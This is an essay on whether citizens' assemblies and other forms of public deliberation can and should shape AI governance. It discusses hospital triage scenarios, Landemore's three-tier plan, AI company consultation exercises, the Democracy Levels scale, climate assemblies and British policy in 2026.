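Asking good questions, weighing benefits against risks and rejecting proposals are signs that people are following the argument, but a sceptic could reasonably ask for a scored test of their understanding. The evidence is enough to reject Schmidt's "no way" if he meant that outsiders can't understand how a face-recognition or diagnostic system works well enough to discuss its use. It doesn't show that they could judge what an unreleased model might do next year, though most people inside the industry might struggle with that too.

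### One hospital, four tasks

How much assembly members need to understand depends on their task. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates four tasks: setting values, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. A hospital might, for example, be thinking of buying the AI system discussed earlier to decide which patients doctors see first in its emergency department.

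Before the purchase, an assembly could decide whether the system may take a patient's age into account, how much longer the average patient should wait so that the system misses fewer urgent cases, and when a nurse may overrule it. These are value judgments that medical or engineering training does not settle. Members would still need experts to tell them which error rates are realistic, because demanding that the system miss no urgent cases would amount to banning it.

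If a triage system starts sending people with chest pain to the back of the queue, engineers and clinicians with access to the system need to find the cause quickly. It might be a software update, a new form at reception or a fault in the patient records. A citizens' assembly would be too slow, would lack the skills, and might have to see private or sensitive information, so Schmidt is right about this task.

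Even here, the experts depend on other people to tell them that something is wrong. Tennison and Davies draw this lesson from a case that did not involve AI, in which faulty accounting software called Horizon led the Post Office to prosecute innocent branch managers. The managers knew their figures were wrong, but for years the people in charge of the system did not believe them. A hospital needs a way for patients and receptionists to report problems, which is different from an assembly.

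The same evening, managers must choose between switching the system off, which means longer waits for everyone, and leaving it running while extra nurses check its decisions. Xiyue suggests that an assembly should already have set limits on that choice. It might have required managers to switch the system off after a certain number of missed emergencies and to tell the affected families within two days. Managers would then act quickly, within limits the public had helped set.

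Some months later, another assembly could review what happened, including whether managers stayed within the limits and whether the limits were any good. Xiyue considers this a natural job for an assembly, and it mostly is. But its members would rely on the engineers' account of the fault, so neither the hospital nor the supplier should choose the witnesses. The assembly also could not replace a court, because citizens who meet for a few weekends cannot compel evidence or award damages. Zhang's members wanted courts and government agencies to decide who is accountable.

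### The problem of speed

In *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, a research review, Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024) record the complaint that participation may not keep up with AI development. The strongest version is that the technology members studied will no longer exist by the time they report. The People's Panel's lesson about the weather is a small example. The British dialogue on self-driving vehicles took about a year from its first workshop to its published report, and AI can change a great deal in that time.

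By late 2026, people building AI were themselves worried about its pace. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, add in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on Washington to back an international slowdown.

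Some of the delay in public deliberation is avoidable. The self-driving workshops finished within three months, and most of the year passed between the last workshop and publication. Zhang's assembly met in October 2023, and the team presented its results on 13 December. The People's Panel gave its recommendations in the same week as the summit. Organisers can get a quick answer if they want one, though four days with 11 people is much less than a full assembly, and these dates exclude the time needed to raise money and recruit members.

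Deciding limits in advance, as in the hospital, also helps, because values usually change more slowly than software. A rule that a nurse may overrule the machine still applies when the supplier releases a new version. But such limits are hard to word. If members write them broadly enough to last, they may end up with something like the Brussels principles, which few people would oppose but which are too vague for any engineer to follow. If they write a precise limit for one system, it may be obsolete within a year, so somebody has to revisit the limits.

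The pace of change in AI is a good reason for a standing body. The People's Panel asked the organisers to continue it to "keep public voice live in a fast-changing AI landscape". A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent, properly resourced assembly on AI. Brussels already has a recurring assembly on climate. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, reports that around 65 residents would meet in autumn 2026 for its fourth edition, on responsible digital technology.

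A standing body has its staff, budget and procedures ready when a question comes up. If its members also stay on, they don't have to learn the subject from scratch each time. But after two years of briefings they would be less like the people they are supposed to represent, and lobbyists would know whom to approach. Replacing some of the members regularly would reduce both problems, though the body would have to teach the newcomers.

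### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, thinks there may not be time even for this. Her preference would be a worldwide series of in-person deliberations leading to a global citizens' assembly. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which Noema magazine published on 4 August 2026, proposes a plan that starts with the quickest method and adds better ones if time allows:

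1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months, showing where regions disagree.
2. People discuss the questions with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct or replace parts of the draft.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, which the United Nations could convene, then approves, amends or replaces the earlier text.

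The result would be a constitution for AI that no court could enforce. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break every day but campaigners can still cite against them.

The first tier is technically plausible. Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and AI companies have already run smaller consultations. Something like the second tier also exists. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, Gardels points to Engaged California, a state platform where residents use AI to help them deliberate about its effects on work and society. Gardels edits Noema and co-founded the institute that publishes it, so he is a sympathetic source.

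The plan gives up representativeness first. People who use chatbots differ from people who don't, and the users who answer a long question about governance will differ from other users. Collecting more responses doesn't fix this, as the thousands of feedback forms from *GM Nation?* showed. The models that summarise the answers also add their own bias. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and tended to show a narrower range of moral views than exists across the world.

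Landemore concedes that such a draft would have limited legitimacy. She defends it by pointing out that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of starting again. But the correction often took a century or more, which makes it a poor precedent for a plan whose main attraction is speed. Schuster and Kilov would object even to a representative version, because they think public input is not enough to make an AI system's decisions legitimate.

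The loss of independence seems more serious. The companies would be asking the public how they should be governed, on their own platforms, and using their own models to write up the replies. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few laboratories would still control all the models. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

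Landemore's September essay with Tang contains a good argument against the August plan. They point out that safety evaluators cannot reassure a rival company or government if the laboratories engage them and set the risk thresholds they use. They call for a citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and governments. If evaluators need that independence, so does a public consultation. The later tiers are supposed to correct the first, but people usually find it easier to edit a draft than to throw it away, so whoever writes the first version has a lasting advantage. It would probably be better for a university or a public body to run the first tier, even though the process would be slower and involve fewer people.

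### Cost and the burden on innovation

Deliberation takes a lot of time, effort and money for what it produces. Pop Stefanija and Heyman call their jury lengthy and demanding for everyone involved. They lost more than half of the people they selected, despite paying them and meeting at weekends. Zhang points out that members, experts and facilitators all need paying, although meeting online saves money.

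Tennison and Davies want many small discussions, because the right answer depends on the setting. People may welcome a chatbot that fixes their broadband but reject one that replaces mental health care. A full assembly for every such decision would be absurd, so Tennison and Davies would rely on existing groups such as trade unions, school governing boards and patient associations. This is much cheaper, but it loses the random selection that is supposed to keep organised interests from dominating.

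The greater harm could be to useful technology. Sieber and colleagues also record the worry that participation will lead to onerous rules. Delay harms people too, such as the patient whom a better diagnostic tool would have saved. Supporters tend to deny that participation and innovation conflict. Tech Policy Press published an article arguing that public input is needed "not to slow innovation, but to ground it in lived experience", and DemocracyNext makes a similar promise in its newsletter.

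Supporters of citizens' assemblies shouldn't promise that deliberation will never slow AI down. An assembly that can't slow anything down only serves to win acceptance, which is what Stilgoe and Cohen object to. The evidence does suggest that members are not automatically hostile to AI. Participants in the deliberative poll became more favourable to it, and those in Zhang's study wanted its medical benefits. But if a government asks people whether a hospital should use a machine to rank its patients, some will say no, and some useful machines will arrive late or not at all.

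## Whether public deliberation changes decisions about AI

Ten years before he proposed citizens' assemblies for AI, Stilgoe doubted how much such exercises achieve. In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* (2014), Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon called engagement "necessary but insufficient" for opening up science and its governance. They had advocated, run and evaluated public dialogues themselves, and they conceded that critics could accuse people like them of over-promising. They worried less about badly run workshops than about good ones that left an institution unchanged. A ministry or a company could hold a dialogue to win trust for a plan it had already made. That would be worse than no dialogue, since opponents of the plan would have to argue against the public's apparent consent.

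### Who takes part and what changes

Arguments about mini-publics are mostly about inputs, such as whether the members resembled the population and whether they heard all sides. Stilgoe and colleagues thought that the legitimacy of engagement also depends on outputs, above all its effect on how institutions govern. An exercise can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a hospital picks fifty residents by lot to consider its AI triage system and gives them four weekends and balanced witnesses, but signs the contract with the supplier before they first meet. The inputs would be good, but the residents could not influence the decision to sign. If a minister instead rewrites a policy after dinner with three chief executives, the discussion changes the policy, but the people consulted don't represent the public.

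Public deliberation can also have bad effects. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, define output legitimacy by the quality of the decision, so an assembly that persuades a government to adopt a bad policy earns none. They argue that no evidence yet shows that assemblies reliably improve outcomes. It is easier to tell whether anything changed at all, though Stilgoe and colleagues thought even that was hard. They wrote that the most important benefits of a dialogue may be inconvenient for the institution that paid for it, or may appear where nobody was looking. This is plausible, but it lets supporters credit any failed exercise with some benefit that nobody measured. That makes the case for engagement very hard to disprove, so an identifiable effect on a decision is better evidence.

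### What the AI companies did

In 2014, Stilgoe and colleagues noted that most innovation happened in private companies, while public engagement overwhelmingly dealt with universities and public bodies. AI companies have since held their own public engagement exercises.

OpenAI started its Democratic Inputs programme in spring 2023. It gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how systems like ChatGPT should behave. OpenAI wanted methods that worked online and with large numbers of people, and required each experiment to include at least 500 participants. Most teams built a variation on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements and software picks out those with broad support.

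Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, read the teams' reports and interviewed representatives of about half of them. Most had enjoyed the programme, and OpenAI had not tried to steer them once it had paid. But many had the impression that the company was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. OpenAI later worked with members of at least two teams. By the time of the review, though, Moats and Ganguly had not heard a clear account of how OpenAI would use public input, and the company had not answered their questions.

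A few interviewees' impressions can't establish what OpenAI intended, and the company had said from the start that this was a pilot whose results would not bind it. Marci Harris, who works on civic technology, told a conference that these exercises are merely "market research" unless something is at stake, though companies usually act on market research.

Moats and Ganguly's more interesting criticism is that OpenAI's call for proposals had limited what could change before anyone voted. They identify six assumptions behind the programme:

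1. Participation has to work at a large scale.
2. It concerns a single general-purpose model.
3. One procedure will suit everybody.
4. The result should be a set of abstract principles.
5. People should agree on those principles.
6. The participants should be a representative sample.

The fourth and fifth assumptions tend to produce statements that nobody can use. Moats and Ganguly's example is "The wisdom of elders is important", which Republicans and Democrats might both accept but which gives a chatbot almost no guidance on how to answer a question. One team, Case Law for AI, avoided this by asking people to choose between possible replies to a specific situation, such as a guest who has outstayed their welcome, and then varying the details. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, worked with African artists on an image generator that would trace each picture back to the artists whose work it drew on,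 so that they could receive credit and payment. Moats and Ganguly think this was the only team that tried to give the people affected some ownership of what the system produced.

Moats and Ganguly also held their own small discussion with teachers in Kolkata, who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. They expected the teachers to complain about Western examples, but the teachers didn't mind those. One worried instead that if teachers across the country used the same tool, students would learn to predict the questions. The exercise was very small, but it shows what organisers can miss if they ask only for principles. Moats and Ganguly add that participants should be free to conclude that they don't need AI at all, an option the OpenAI programme did not really offer.

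The result of Anthropic's exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, is easier to trace. Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles, called a constitution, and uses a second AI system to check answers against it. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the public's principles slightly and trained a research model on them. CIP reports that this model was less biased on a range of stereotypes than Anthropic's comparison model, and performed equally well in mathematics, language understanding, helpfulness and harmlessness. CIP was assessing its own project, but the result does counter the worry that letting the public write the rules would make the product worse.

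Customers did not use the research model, but *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a model that it did release. Although it was only one clause, this is the clearest case from these company exercises of the public's words reaching a product.

Meta measured its participants' opinions most carefully. Its Community Forum on generative AI, which Stanford's CDDRL helped to run, involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They met by video in 166 small groups, with AI-assisted moderation, and questioned panels of competing experts. Their topics included whether chatbots should seem human, whether they should remember past conversations, and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. A control group in each country did not deliberate, so the researchers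 could separate the effect of the discussions from other influences on people's opinions. Participants became more positive about AI, and the views of people who used it moved closer to the views of those who didn't.

This is good evidence of how deliberation affected the participants. CDDRL's announcement covers their views but not Meta's response, so it isn't evidence of any effect on the company.

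### Grading how much power a company gives up

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much of a decision an organisation has handed over. They took the idea partly from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control also passes in stages. Their example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
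|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | Advises when the company asks | The company interprets the advice as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a decision that stands by default | The public's rules take effect unless the company uses a veto procedure that it set beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the rules if that is feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically on an agreed trigger | A new binding process begins, for example, before each major release |
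| 5 | Decides when and how such processes happen | Public bodies that check one another decide when to revisit the rules |

Fourteen researchers place Meta's forums at level 1 and say that Anthropic's exercise was arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. Two of them worked at Meta and another at Remesh, a company that led one of OpenAI's ten teams, so the group had little reason to rate these efforts too low.

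The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for the worry Stilgoe and colleagues raised in 2014. At level 1, a company can quietly drop a recommendation, and outsiders may never know whether the company considered it, whereas at level 2 the company has to follow a known procedure to reject one. Anthropic could have reached level 2 with little effort by deciding in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles.

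A process can rank high on the scale without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4 for those cases, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against moving up the scale too fast, because a company may bind itself to a decision that participants did not understand or that someone manipulated.

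The scale could also make a company look better than it should, because an organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. It might let the public set rules for its chatbot's behaviour, at level 3, but decide alone when to release a more dangerous model. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for public control is strongest when a decision burdens other people, those people can't easily opt out, and the stakes justify the expense. One of their examples is the safety threshold that a model must meet before release. The company exercises mostly dealt with how a chatbot should behave, and Stilgoe considers such rules inside the machine secondary.

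It is also unclear why a company would give up control over its most important decisions. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing power can harm a company less than regulation, forced reorganisation or a loss of public trust, and that companies can act faster than governments. Moats and Ganguly don't expect OpenAI to police itself. They don't doubt the good intentions of the people involved, but say such exercises may be a smoke screen against regulation. Both views could be right about different companies, or about the same company at different times. A company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it wants, unless it finds a way to make the promise legally binding.

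### What governments did with climate assemblies

The best British evidence on what public bodies do with citizens' recommendations comes from climate policy. Since 2019, public bodies and charities across the UK have held citizens' assemblies and juries on reaching net zero emissions. In *Citizen deliberation in Net Zero governance*, Ainscough, Killeen and colleagues (2025) judged these assemblies and juries against four aims that their advocates often cite.

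The assemblies largely achieved their first aim, which was to tell policymakers what people want and how they live. The second aim was to encourage action by showing that the public would support it. Members' proposals were consistently more ambitious than existing policy, but Ainscough and colleagues found no clear case in which an assembly had made policy more ambitious. The third aim was to build trust. People who took part came to trust institutions more, but this effect faded if the body that had commissioned the assembly did not then seem to act. The fourth aim was to hold governments to account, and very few assemblies have been given that task.

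These results are discouraging for anyone who expects an assembly's recommendations to become law automatically. They should also discourage governments from using an assembly on AI as political cover. Few people outside the climate assemblies had heard of them, and there is little evidence about how they affected the trust of those who had. Members noticed when their recommendations were not acted on. A government that ignored its assembly would disappoint the few dozen people who took part, and it would have spent a lot of money with little reason to expect more public confidence.

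Assemblies have sometimes had more influence. Hutton Ferris and Kniess cite Ireland, where public deliberation helped to legalise abortion, a popular reform that neither major party had been willing to take up. Voters made the final decision in a referendum. In the smaller case of the SPICE balloon test, the funders could postpone the experiment while the team consulted people. In both cases, the discussion could influence a decision that somebody had the power to make.

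### Assemblies and organised politics

Some political scientists would expect the climate assemblies to have had little effect. They argue that democracy works through large, lasting groups such as parties, unions, churches and social movements, whose members keep defending their interests after a vote. These groups compromise because they will face one another again, and the losers accept defeat because they may win next time. People drawn by lot have no such ties, so nobody remains to fight for their recommendations once an assembly ends. A few dozen people can't stand in for these groups, even if they resemble the population in age and income, because they don't have to live with the agreements they make.

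Supporters of this view can point to the ten-year American argument over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated it at first, but patients and donors' families, who had their own ideas of fairness, won a place in it. Most of those involved could accept the result, though it did not please everyone. In Minnesota, a coalition called ISAIAH brought together Muslim centres, churches, rural organisers and hundreds of childcare centres. It nearly split in 2022, when its members disagreed about the Supreme Court ruling that removed the constitutional right to abortion. They negotiated and stayed together, and in 2023 they helped to win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority, which no assembly could have done.

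This is a persuasive account of how laws get passed, and it fits the climate results well. It is less helpful to people who have no organisation. Illustrators can form a union, but the patients whom a hospital's software will rank next year don't yet know they will be affected. The groups already organised around AI policy also include the companies, which have more money than anyone else. A ten-year negotiation would also be a poor way to govern a technology that changes every few months.

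Some of these critics accept that citizens' juries can have a supporting role, and Hutton Ferris and Kniess try to define that role. They would normally leave the final decision to elected politicians, who have to answer to voters, weigh one policy against another and hold together the coalition that a lasting policy needs. But parliaments can't debate everything, so civil servants settle many moral questions that no elected politician considers. Hutton Ferris and Kniess think assemblies are most useful for questions like these that are too small for parliament but large enough to justify the cost. One question of about the right size is how long the average patient should wait so that a triage system misses fewer emergencies.

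Using assemblies only for questions that parliament can't reach would give them a narrower job than Stilgoe's argument suggests, since he is concerned with the overall direction of AI. The Irish case suggests that this limit is too strict. Abortion was a very large question, and an assembly helped because the parties had avoided it. A better rule might be to use assemblies for questions that parliament avoids as well, and to leave the decision with politicians or voters in both cases.

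Hutton Ferris and Kniess see a difficulty with assemblies that only advise, because listening to people only within limits set by officials shows them rather little respect. Level 2 of Ovadya and colleagues' scale offers a way to address this, as they intend it for regulators as well as companies. A health department, for example, could promise to adopt an assembly's rules on triage by default. Ministers could still reject a rule, but the department would have to publish its reasons within three months.

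### Britain in 2026

The demand for a permanent assembly on AI in the University of Edinburgh report came from a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, who were not chosen by lot. Because the meeting was short and most participants had a professional interest, the proposal shows what informed insiders want. The university links it to a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, in which 60 per cent of UK adults did not feel they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The survey is evidence of dissatisfaction, but people who feel unheard may prefer a stronger parliament or a vote to an assembly they will probably never sit on.

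A second, international campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, aims to make local assemblies and global citizen deliberation a central part of international AI governance. Connected by Data, which organised the People's Panel on AI, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the University of Glasgow. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance, and in September it held workshops on a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. Like Landemore's three-tier plan, the campaign depends on international bodies agreeing to consider what citizens recommend.

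Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that advanced AI deserved "serious scrutiny and informed public debate", but did not say how the public would take part.

On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his four principles: people should be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong; developers should be open about risks with governments and the public; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good. These principles give the public a right to information and some grounds for confidence, but no role in decisions. The statement does not mention an assembly, a dialogue or a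 consultation.

Burnham said instead that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This is a serious answer to Stilgoe, and close to the one Senator Kennedy gave the biologists. Elected governments have a better claim to decide than companies do, and openness and independent checks would give the public more than reassurance. But Burnham also called the day the start of a "new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The people he described talking to were government safety experts, other leaders and the heads of AI laboratories. Stilgoe had complained that at Asilomar the people who built a technology also set the terms for discussing it.

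Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Before they start negotiating, ministers could ask a citizens' assembly what would make AI a force for good. That is a question about values, whereas engineers can advise on whether a system is under control.
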